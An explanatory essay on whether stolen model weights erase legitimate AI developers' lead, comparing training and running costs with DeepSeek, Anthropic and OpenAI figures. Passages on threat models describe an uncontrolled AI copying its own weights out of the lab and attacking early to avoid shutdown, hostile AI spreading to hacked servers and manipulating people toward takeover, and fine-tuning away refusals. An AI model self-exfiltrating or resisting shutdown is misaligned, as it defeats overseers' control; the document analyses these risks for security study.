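# What Stolen Model Weights Are Worth: Training Cost, Running Cost and the Lead of Legitimate AI Developers

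## Model weights, and the argument that theft cancels a lead in resources

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. To run a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a computer turns a piece of text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers using billions of weights, and produces a prediction of the text that comes next. Anyone who has the weights and the right software and chips can run the model. Developers spend heavily to produce the weights and then store them in files, which a thief can copy.

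Such a theft matters to a wider dispute about AI risk. Some people expect lawful developers and governments to keep dangerous users of AI in check, because the lawful side has far more money and computing power. Others object that much of this money and computing power goes into producing weights, and a thief gets the weights without paying to produce them.

### How training sets the weights, and why they are easy to copy

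In a study of how AI companies could protect their model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The term covers both weights in the narrow sense, which the computer multiplies by its inputs, and biases, which it adds to the result.

These numbers start out random, and the model's output is gibberish until training adjusts them. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words (three English words make about four tokens). The training program feeds in text, has the model predict the next token, and measures how far the prediction was from the token that actually followed. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. A weight $w$ becomes $w - \eta \, \partial L /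 \partial w$, where $L$ is the error, $\partial L / \partial w$ is the rate at which the error grows as $w$ grows, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A frontier developer, meaning one whose models are among the most capable of their time, repeats this over trillions of tokens on thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

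Inference, or running the model, does not change the weights. The computer takes the user's tokens, calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each pass takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, which is why a developer can pay for training once and then sell answers cheaply.

The finished weights are a large but ordinary file, so a thief can copy them exactly without understanding what any of the numbers does. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. A trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. RAND sees the size of frontier models as some help to the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to monitor or block than the theft of a model's architecture. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, including how many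 layers it has and how they connect. An engineer can memorize it, and many more employees need to know it than need access to the weights. But developers sell access to their models over the internet around the clock, so they cannot keep the weights on a machine with no network connection. Once strangers have the file, the developer cannot recall it, as Meta found when its LLaMA model leaked in 2023.

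### The hopeful argument

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the hopeful argument at least twice. In July 2024, he defended Meta's practice of publishing model weights for anyone to download against the worry that criminals would download them too. According to TIME, he said companies and governments would use their own AI to police less sophisticated actors. As long as everyone had models of a similar generation, institutions with more computing power could "check bad actors with less compute".

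Zuckerberg returned to the point in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that people in a free society own tools that can do good or harm, but the police and the army have more weapons and better means of gathering intelligence. He similarly expects defenders to have the computing power to get "significantly more intelligence from the same models" and, in some cases, to have more advanced models.

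A developer can therefore use computing power in two ways. One is training, which can produce a better model than anyone with fewer chips could train. The other is inference, where more computing power lets the developer run more copies of the model (a copy is one running instance) or have each copy work longer on a problem.

The lawful side needs an advantage of this kind because it has handicaps that its opponents don't. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post on whether AI systems that follow their operators' intentions could hold off hostile ones, takes the law to be the main handicap. A company that operates a defensive AI system is liable for what the system does and may have few legal options outside its clients' servers. A police force has wider powers, but it can act only on its territory and only once someone has broken a law. A hostile AI system, or a criminal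 using one, can spread to any server it can hack, hire people with money from hacked accounts, and manipulate whoever is useful. The post adds an older problem from security studies, which is that an attacker has to find only one of the many weak points a defender has to secure. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust even a well-behaved AI system enough to let it defend them.

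Despite these handicaps, the lawful side has advantages that a fugitive finds hard to get. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists legal access to money and manpower, open channels of communication, public credibility and cooperation with the authorities. The hopeful argument is that these advantages, with computing power first among them, outweigh the handicaps. The post leaves the balance uncertain, partly on the grounds that a hostile system needs to win in only one domain, if that domain is enough for a takeover.

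The hopeful argument is open to two doubts even if no weights are stolen. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that not all large actors are benevolent, and that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Meta's for their own purposes. An actor with many chips may still behave badly, so "the legitimate side" has to mean something narrower than "whoever has the most computing power".

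Zuckerberg raises the other doubt himself, granting that a self-improving AI system might find ways to get a hundred times more intelligence, or better, out of each gigawatt of data centre. Such a system could then be more powerful than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's chips. As a remedy, he proposes that several developers reach that stage at around the same time and that people keep the large majority of computing power working on their own goals. If he is right about the hundredfold gain, chip counts are a poor measure of who is ahead, at least while only one side has the more efficient software.

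### The objection in four premises

The objection from theft runs as follows.

(A) Training a frontier model costs vastly more than running it.

(B) Stolen weights hand over what the training bought.

(C) The thief can afford to run the model.

(D) The stolen model stays useful long enough to matter.

Therefore, the theft of weights removes much of the lead that legitimate developers and governments get from their larger resources.

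Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, gives most of this reasoning in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He says that whoever gets the weights avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more if talent and infrastructure are counted, and that running the model costs a negligible amount by comparison.

"Running cost" in premise A can mean the cost of generating one token, of running one copy for a year, or of running a whole service with millions of users. Training clearly costs more than generating one token, but it is far from clear that it costs more than running the whole service. The objection can still hold, because a thief doesn't have to serve millions of customers. The thief only has to cover the cost of inference for their own purpose, and breaking into one bank takes much less inference than running an economy.

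Premise B rests on the idea that weights sum up everything that went into them, which RAND lists as computing power, training data, and the algorithmic improvements the developer used. A competitor who wants to reproduce the weights has to assemble all of this. According to RAND, a thief who already has them needs only enough computing power for inference and knowledge of the architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. Nevo adds that the architecture cannot always be fully worked out from the weights and that the thief needs some knowledge of machine learning, but he considers both points minor compared with producing the weights.

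A thief has more freedom to misuse a model than a paying customer does. Customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off, but the developer can do neither when the model runs on the thief's machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Nevo points out that a little further training can remove the refusals.

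Premise C does not follow from premise A, because premise A is about a ratio and premise C is about an absolute sum. If training costs grow a thousandfold and running costs grow a hundredfold, the ratio becomes ten times more favorable to the thief, but fewer thieves can pay to run the model. However much a thief saves on training, whether they can pay the running costs depends on their budget and on the job.

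On premise D, Nevo's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised the doubt that the next generation of models will soon overtake whatever the thief took. Nevo answered that this depends on what one fears. In a long contest between countries for economic and strategic advantage, he thinks it matters that a model ages, though a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the fear is that someone uses a model to do one terrible thing, the release of a better model a few months later does not remove the danger, because the old one can still do it. This seems right, but it assumes that the world stays as vulnerable as it was on the day of the theft. People who make the hopeful argument reject that assumption because they expect defenders to spend those months using better models to repair the weak points.

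The conclusion depends on all four premises. If running a model cost about as much as training it, an actor that could afford to use stolen weights could nearly have afforded to train its own model, so theft would save it little. If the thief lacks something else the model needs, or can't get the electricity and chips to run it, the thief can't use the weights. And if the model is obsolete within weeks, legitimate developers regain their lead by continuing the work they had already planned.

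### Capability lead and computing lead

So far, "lead" has meant two things. A capability lead is how much better the legitimate side's best model is than the best one its opponent can run. A computing lead is the ratio of the legitimate side's inference computing power to its opponent's.

Suppose a criminal gang with 100 chips steals a copy of a model's weights from a developer with 100,000 chips. The model can complete 80 of the 100 tasks on a test of hacking skill, while the best model the gang can get lawfully completes 40. A set of ten chips can run 50 copies of the developer's model at once, so the developer could run 500,000 copies.

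| | Before the theft | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's best model | 80 tasks | 80 tasks |
| Gang's best model | 40 tasks | 80 tasks |
| Developer's chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Gang's chips | 100 | 100 |

The theft has eliminated the developer's 40-task lead in capability, but the developer still has 1,000 times as much computing power, because copying a file produces no chips. The gang can run 500 copies of the stolen model, while the developer can run 500,000.

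The effect of the theft therefore depends on whether the developer's advantage came from having a better model or from running more copies of it. Some jobs mostly require quantity. A defender who wants to check every line of code in a country's power stations needs a great many copies, so a thousandfold advantage in chips helps a lot. Other jobs need only a small number of copies, provided the model is good. If a thief's 500 copies can find one unguarded weakness and use it before anyone repairs it, the developer's extra 499,500 copies may make no difference.

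The hopeful argument is more vulnerable to theft if it relies on the lawful side having better models. Zuckerberg's 2024 claim relied only on the lead in computing. He assumed that everyone would have similar models, and stealing the weights only brings that situation about. Meta's position in 2026 is partly vulnerable. The company wants developers to give governments early versions of new models during training, so that officials can find and repair security flaws before the public gets access. A thief who took the same early versions would remove that head start.

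### Who the thief might be

A rogue actor is anyone who uses a model outside its developer's control, and the four premises apply differently to the three main kinds.

Criminal groups have little computing power of their own and could never have trained a frontier model, so premise A is strongest for them. Premise C is doubtful, because they have to rent, buy or steal enough chips to do something worthwhile without drawing attention.

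An uncontrolled AI system may steal its own weights by copying them to machines outside the developer's reach. It has no lawful income and no data centre. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a system that escapes from the laboratory during or soon after development. In this scenario, the system attacks early, despite a poor chance of success, because it expects its developer to shut it down or delete it otherwise. For such a system, premise D requires only that the weights stay useful for as long as the attack lasts.

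Hostile states already own large data centres, and some train capable models themselves. They have the computing power to run what they steal, and legitimate developers have a far smaller computing lead over them than over a gang. Unlike a gang, a state that had planned to train its own model can run the stolen one on the chips it had set aside for training, so the theft narrows the computing lead too.

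## How the ratio of training cost to running cost is calculated

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its model weights, has released unusually complete figures for the training and running costs that premise A compares. Training its V3 model in 2024 cost about as much as renting one machine with eight AI chips for 40 years, but only about as much as running DeepSeek's whole service for 64 days.

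### Where the 2 and the 6 come from

Engineers measure a language model's computation by counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. To read or write a token, the computer uses each weight about once, multiplying an input by the weight and adding the product to a running total. A model with $N$ weights therefore needs about $2N$ operations per token.

Training begins with the same forward pass, which again takes $2N$ operations per token. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. Suppose a weight $w$ multiplies an input $x$, and the product goes into a total $y$. The computer has already calculated $\partial L / \partial y$, the rate at which the error grows as $y$ grows. It multiplies this rate by $x$ to determine which way to move the weight. It also multiplies the rate by $w$ to determine how the error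 depends on $x$, because $x$ came from an earlier layer whose weights need correcting too. Each multiplication comes with an addition, as in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per weight and brings the total to six.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this count to estimate training computation, and researchers still rely on it. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), for example, uses the same factors of 2 and 6. Updating the weights at the end of each step adds almost no computation, because it happens only once per batch of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batches of up to 94.4 million tokens in the training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro model.

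If $D$ is the number of training tokens, then

$$\frac{\text{operations to train}}{\text{operations to run, per token}} \approx \frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D.$$

Training takes as many operations as running the finished model over three times as much text as it trained on.

For many recent models, $N$ is smaller than the total number of weights because it counts only the weights used for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, called the active parameters, so $N$ is 37 billion.

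$N$ then cancels out of the ratio. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, and the smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion, on 32 trillion. Their ratios are almost the same, at 99 trillion and 96 trillion tokens, but running V4-Flash takes only about a quarter as many operations per token. Premise C, that the thief can afford to run the model, therefore depends on $N$.

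The formula fits measured training runs well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports training a model with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The formula predicts $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The run took about 6,300 hours of chip time at roughly 415 trillion operations per second, which comes to $9.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations.

### DeepSeek-V3: 40 years of one machine or 64 days of the service

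According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives $6 \times 37 \text{ billion} \times 14.8 \text{ trillion}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Running the model over 44.4 trillion tokens would take the same number of operations.

DeepSeek also reported the chip time in GPU-hours. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computation, and a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 GPUs and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour per GPU.

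| Stage of V3's training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First pass over text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training, including reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These costs cover only the final training run. DeepSeek left out the cost of its earlier research and its trial experiments with architectures, algorithms and data, so the total development cost was higher.

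The running cost comes from DeepSeek's March 2025 overview of its inference system. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures, which cover the 24 hours up to noon China time on 28 February 2025. In that time DeepSeek served V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, from an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800s each. At $2 per GPU-hour, the service cost $226.75 \times 8 \times 24 \times \$2 = \$87{,}072$ a day. Dividing the training cost by this daily cost gives 64 days. One machine costs $384 a day, so the training cost would cover running one machine for 14,521 days, or about 40 years.

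The 64-day figure is less surprising given that training and serving used similar numbers of machines. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, which would fill 256 machines, and pre-training took less than two months. The service then used 227 machines on average and 278 at its peak, so it took about two months to use as much chip time as training had. The rental price doesn't affect this result because training and serving used the same type of chip. If an H800 cost $4 an hour, both bills would double and the answer would still be 64 days.

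The same figures give a cost per copy. The service generated 168 billion tokens during the day, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so about 93,000 copies must have been generating text at any one moment, at a cost of about 94 cents per copy per day.

| What DeepSeek's training bill is compared with | Running cost per day | Time until running costs match training |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, as a share of the full service | $0.94 | about 16,000 years |
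| One eight-GPU machine | $384 | about 40 years |
| The smallest installation of DeepSeek's design (22 machines) | $8,448 | about 22 months |
| The whole service (227 machines on average) | $87,072 | 64 days |

The one-machine figure measures chip time, since DeepSeek did not serve V3 from single machines. Its system spread the model across groups of four machines to process users' text and groups of 18 to generate answers, so the smallest complete installation has 22. Other set-ups need less hardware but cost more per token. The comparison also makes the service look slightly better than it should, because the training cost leaves out the extra reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

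*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's training figures, because V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, took 30.84 million. But the chip time is consistent with the reported model size and amount of text. If 2.664 million GPU-hours produced $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. That rate is unremarkable, since the run in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* got 415 trillion from Nvidia chips of the same generation. Anyone can confirm the model's size from the published weights, but outsiders cannot verify that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

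### Why writing a token costs more than the formula predicts

The raw count of operations would have predicted a period longer than 64 days. DeepSeek's customers sent 608 billion tokens that day, but the system had processed 342 billion of them in earlier requests and could fetch those results from disk. It had to read the other 266 billion and write 168 billion in response, for a total of 434 billion. At this rate the service would need 102 days to process the 44.4 trillion tokens that the formula counts as equal to V3's training.

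The chips did fewer useful operations per second when they served customers than when they trained the model. DeepSeek reported how many tokens per second a machine reads and how many it writes. Multiplying those speeds by $2N$, or 74 billion operations per token, gives operations per second.

| Task | Useful operations per second per chip |
|---|---|
| Training V3 | about 343 trillion |
| Reading users' text | about 298 trillion |
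| Writing answers | about 137 trillion |

Reading is nearly as efficient as training because all the text is available at once, so the computer can process thousands of tokens together. Writing happens one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) explains that these two phases of inference put different demands on the hardware.

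Memory access limits how fast a model can write. A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before multiplying by it, and fetching takes much longer than multiplying. If the chip uses each fetched weight for only one user's next token, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Operators therefore process many users' requests in a batch, using each fetched weight to compute the next token for all of them.

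A mixture-of-experts model needs especially large batches. Each token in V3 goes to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so a batch of 320 tokens gives each expert only ten on average. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that different tokens activate different experts, so the system may have to load nearly all 671 billion weights for a large batch. Using 37 billion parameters per token then keeps the cost low only if there are enough users to share the loading. DeepSeek had enough users, and it spread text generation over 144 chips at a time so that each chip held only a few experts and each expert received plenty of tokens. It had also designed V3's attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, to do far more arithmetic per byte fetched. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* puts this increase at more than a hundredfold over standard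 attention.

Even with all this engineering, generating text used 2.5 times as much chip time per operation as training did. The money spent on V3's entire training would have paid for generating about 18.6 trillion tokens. That is about 1.25 tokens for every token of training text, whereas the formula gives three.

The ratio depends on the software used to run the model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an outside attempt to match DeepSeek's system using 96 rented H100s, which are closely related to the H800s DeepSeek uses. Each machine generated 22,300 tokens per second, against DeepSeek's 14,800, at about $0.20 per million tokens. At that price, V3's training bill would buy 28 trillion output tokens. However, LMSYS tested with inputs of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's real users averaged nearly 5,000 tokens of preceding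 text for each output token, which makes each one harder to generate. The test is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek did not make up its serving figures, but weaker evidence that others could beat them.

Newer chips reduce the running cost further. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI325X* puts the cost of running R1 on a recent Nvidia system at $0.07 per million tokens. DeepSeek paid about $0.20 per million tokens it actually computed, though with a different mix of reading and writing. The same chips would also make training cheaper, and a thief saves only what training would cost now. Dividing V3's 2024 training cost by today's running cost would therefore overstate the ratio, making it appear to have tripled.

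### Long contexts, reinforcement learning and other omissions

The $2N$ in the formula is a simplification. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives the cost of one pass over a token as

$$2N + 2 \, n_{\text{layer}} \, n_{\text{ctx}} \, d_{\text{model}},$$

where $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the number of tokens in the context (the text the model is working with), and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of each layer. The second term is the cost of attention. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a term for the model's vocabulary and works out that both extras shrink relative to $2N$ as models get larger, if the context stays the same length.

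Contexts have grown longer. V4-Pro has 61 layers with a width of 7,168. In a model of that shape with ordinary attention, the second term would be 3.6 billion operations at a context of 4,096 tokens, less than 4% of the 98 billion in $2N$. At a million tokens it would be 874 billion, about nine times $2N$. DeepSeek redesigned the attention in V4 to avoid most of these operations. It estimates that at a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as the previous model, V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

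Long contexts also make training more expensive. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a model with 259 million weights took 27.9 GPU-hours to train on texts of 512 tokens and 83.4 GPU-hours on texts of 32,000 tokens. The total amount of text was the same, so the formula would have given the same cost for both. But a developer can do most of the training on short texts. DeepSeek started V4 at 4,000 tokens and lengthened the texts in stages, and the long-text stage of V3's training took only 4% of the GPU-hours. A user who asks a model to work through a large body of code can't substitute short texts. Long contexts therefore probably raise running costs more than training costs and lower the ratio.

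Reinforcement learning raises the ratio of training cost to running cost. The $D$ in $6ND$ usually covers only the first pass over text. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, at $2N$ operations per token, and is then trained on them, at $6N$. If the attempts total $D_{\text{RL}}$ tokens and each is used once, training takes as many operations as running the model over $3D + 4D_{\text{RL}}$ tokens. This count understates the chip time needed for reinforcement learning. At DeepSeek's serving speeds, the $2N$ operations of generation would take as much chip time as $5N$ operations of training, so generating the attempts takes nearly as long as training on them. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a small study on one four-GPU workstation, reinforcement learning used the most computation because every step had to generate several answers to each prompt.

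The share of training that comes after the first pass over text varies widely. For V3, DeepSeek counted 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives about 9 days out of 56, or 16%. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 18,000 of 53,000 GPU-hours, or 34%, mostly spent training the model to imitate worked examples. That project started from a model that had already been through its first pass, which makes the share look bigger. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as maths and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. A $6ND$ estimate for V4 leaves out all of this work.

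Developers also run other models to generate some of their training text, and whoever steals the weights avoids that cost too. Arcee, an American company, released Trinity Large in 2026 with 13 billion active parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that the model trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a collection for which a partner firm generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. If the models that wrote this text had as many active parameters as Trinity Large, generating it would have taken about 16% as many operations as the training, and more than 16% as much chip time.

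The share of the chips' capacity that training uses also varies. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares small models that match in size, languages and length of training. Those with 32 experts typically needed 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as those with one, and the share of capacity in use was 22.0% rather than 35.7%. Fine-tuning and alignment can be far less efficient. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations in 4,000 GPU-hours for these stages, which works out at 8% of the chips' capacity. Owners and renters pay for chips by the hour, so GPU-hours, where a developer discloses them, are a better basis for the ratio than operations.

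### The calculation for other models

DeepSeek has since replaced V3, and in mid-2026 it estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. The table below repeats the calculation for other models, keeping the size of the service fixed at that of DeepSeek's in 2025. The V4-Pro row is an estimate. It uses the formula's result of $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations for the model's initial training on text, about three times V3's, and assumes that DeepSeek got as many operations from each GPU-hour as it had with V3.

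| Model | Training GPU-hours | Time on one eight-GPU machine | Time on 227 such machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30.84 million | 440 years | 23 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.79 million | 40 years | 64 days |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | 1.38 million | 20 years | 32 days |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | 0.25 million | 3.6 years | 6 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), estimate | 7.9 million | 112 years | 6 months |

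EngGPT2 is the only 2026 model in the table with a published training total. Its developers put it at about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000, at €2 an hour, nearly all of it for the initial training on text. An organisation that rented 227 machines to serve EngGPT2 would spend that much within a week. The table's GPU-hours are for different chips (EngGPT2 used the older A100), so the rows can be compared only by order of magnitude. A cheap model like EngGPT2 would also serve many more users from 227 machines than Llama 3.1 405B could.

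Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights, is a second check on the formula. Its main training run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and used 512 GPUs for 9.5 days, then 1,024 GPUs for 35 more. The formula then gives about 300 trillion operations per second per GPU, somewhat below V3's rate. The whole process, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Its developers then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce an improved version, which added about 8% to the GPU time.

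### What is unknown about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best models have the weights most worth stealing, generally do not publish those models' active parameters, training tokens or GPU-hours, so outsiders have to infer them. A dollar estimate such as Nevo's "at least hundreds of millions" may cover the final training run alone or include the experiments as well, and the two totals can differ widely. Outsiders also don't know how much of the training is reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 2024 figure of 0.2% is a poor guide to models trained on tasks for far longer, and if reinforcement learning now takes as much chip time as the first pass over text, a $6ND$ estimate is only half the true total. To estimate running cost, an outsider would need to know how many chips serve each model, and companies seldom report this separately from their total spending.

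Suppose a final training run at this scale costs $500 million, or 250 million GPU-hours at $2 each, and the developer then serves the model from 100,000 chips. One eight-GPU machine would need about 3,600 years to use as much chip time as the training run, 90 times longer than for V3. The whole service would need 104 days, less than twice as long as for V3, because a developer that can afford a much larger training run usually also has many more customers and needs more chips to serve them.

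The same calculation applies to thieves. A gang with ten machines could run this model for more than 350 years before it had spent as much as the training cost. A state running the stolen weights on 100,000 of its own chips would reach that point in 104 days.

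## What company accounts show about training and running costs

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has now published enough about its spending to replace some of this guesswork. In October 2026 it applied to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a company to open its accounts to investors. The accounts cover the whole company, so they don't give the cost of any one model, but they allow an estimate of how a frontier developer divides its computing between building models and serving them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly $2.50 on training, research and internal use for every dollar it spent running Claude for paying customers.

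### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is preliminary, and the company may still change it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure (mainly chips, data centres and power) over six months, up from $2.33 billion in the same period a year earlier. Its "cost of revenue", or what it spent on delivering what it sold, was $2.38 billion, mostly for inference for paying customers.

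*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates spending on training, research and internal use by subtracting the cost of revenue and the most that free access to Claude could have cost from the total. Anthropic does not disclose how much of the remainder went on training.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
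| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, divided by cost of revenue | 1.2 | 2.5 | Arithmetic |

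The $5.93 billion is a minimum because the subtraction treats the entire cost of revenue as computing. If Anthropic spent some of that money on anything else, more of the computing went to training and research. The allowance for free access is also generous, since for 2025 it almost exactly equals the company's whole sales and marketing bill, which Hindustan Times reports as $120 million.

However, free users need inference too. If the cost of serving them counts as running cost, the ratio for 2026 falls from 2.5 to about 2.0, and the ratio for 2025 falls to just over 1. Other inference is counted in the same category as training, such as when Anthropic's engineers have Claude write code or when a model generates attempts during reinforcement learning. The 2.5 is therefore the ratio of development costs to the cost of serving paying customers, and the ratio of training computation to inference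 computation must be lower.

The split between training and running costs also depends on how the company's accountants divide the cost of shared computing. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how it divides the bill. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a group of Amazon data centres with a million chips, most of which served Claude's users. In the evening Anthropic used some of these chips for training runs, which it paused during the day when demand rose. Suppose a chip costs $48 a day and spends 16 hours serving users and 8 hours training. An accountant who divides the cost by hours of use would assign $32 to serving and $16 to training. Another might argue that the company rented the chip to meet daytime demand and would otherwise have left it idle at night,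 so the full $48 belongs to serving. Both methods are defensible, but they give very different ratios of training cost to running cost.

Anthropic's ratio of development to serving costs doubled in a year because serving costs grew more slowly. Revenue rose 14-fold and development computing about fivefold, but the cost of revenue rose only 2.3-fold. Greater efficiency probably explains part of this. A shortage of computing explains some of the rest, since Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more than it had. The number of chips it could spare for customers therefore limited its serving costs, and the ratio would have been lower if it had had more chips for them.

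Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion from July to September, more than in the previous six months together, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion went on capacity under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has reserved, so serving may have taken a larger share of the bill than in the spring. The higher price also makes spending a worse guide to how much computation took place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it comes online.

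### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's spending shows a similar split, though the evidence is less direct. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated the company's 2024 spending from investor documents that journalists had seen. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research computing for 2024, bringing total development computing to $5 billion. The documents were from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

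Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives more recent figures, based on audited accounts that he says the Financial Times verified.

| OpenAI's spending | Development | Serving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, computing only (Epoch AI's estimate) | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 |
| 2024, audited R&D and cost of revenue | $7.81 billion | $2.65 billion | 2.9 |
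| 2025, audited R&D and cost of revenue | $19.18 billion | $7.5 billion | 2.6 |
| 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 1.8 |

The audited research and development (R&D) figures normally include salaries, so they overstate spending on computing. The payments to Microsoft are closer to spending on computing alone, but they leave out whatever OpenAI paid other suppliers. The Microsoft payments account for 81% of the cost of revenue but only 55% of R&D, which suggests that the ratio for computing in 2025 was between those in the two rows.

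Epoch's 2024 ratio is probably too high as well, because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products and pays for that inference itself. Epoch thinks Microsoft's bill may have been smaller than OpenAI's. If the two bills were equal, total inference spending was $3.6 billion and the ratio was 1.4.

### Experiments and final training runs

These ratios count all of a developer's spending on development computing, of which the final training run is a small part. Epoch estimated that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released over roughly the same period cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The estimate is rough. For GPT-4.5, one of the larger models, Epoch assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low values together give a cost of $130 million, and the high values $1.2 billion.

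OpenAI's case is not unusual. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. To cost each released model's final run, they estimated its operations, converted them to chip time and multiplied by a rental price.

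| Company | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video models, one of which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the video models, the share drops to 12.2%. The assumptions about reinforcement learning are also imprecise. Denain and Wu's text assumes it uses 5% to 20% of the chips' capacity, but their appendix assumes 1% to 10%, which would raise the estimated cost of the final runs. Still, only a very large error of this kind would raise the final runs' share from a tenth to a majority.

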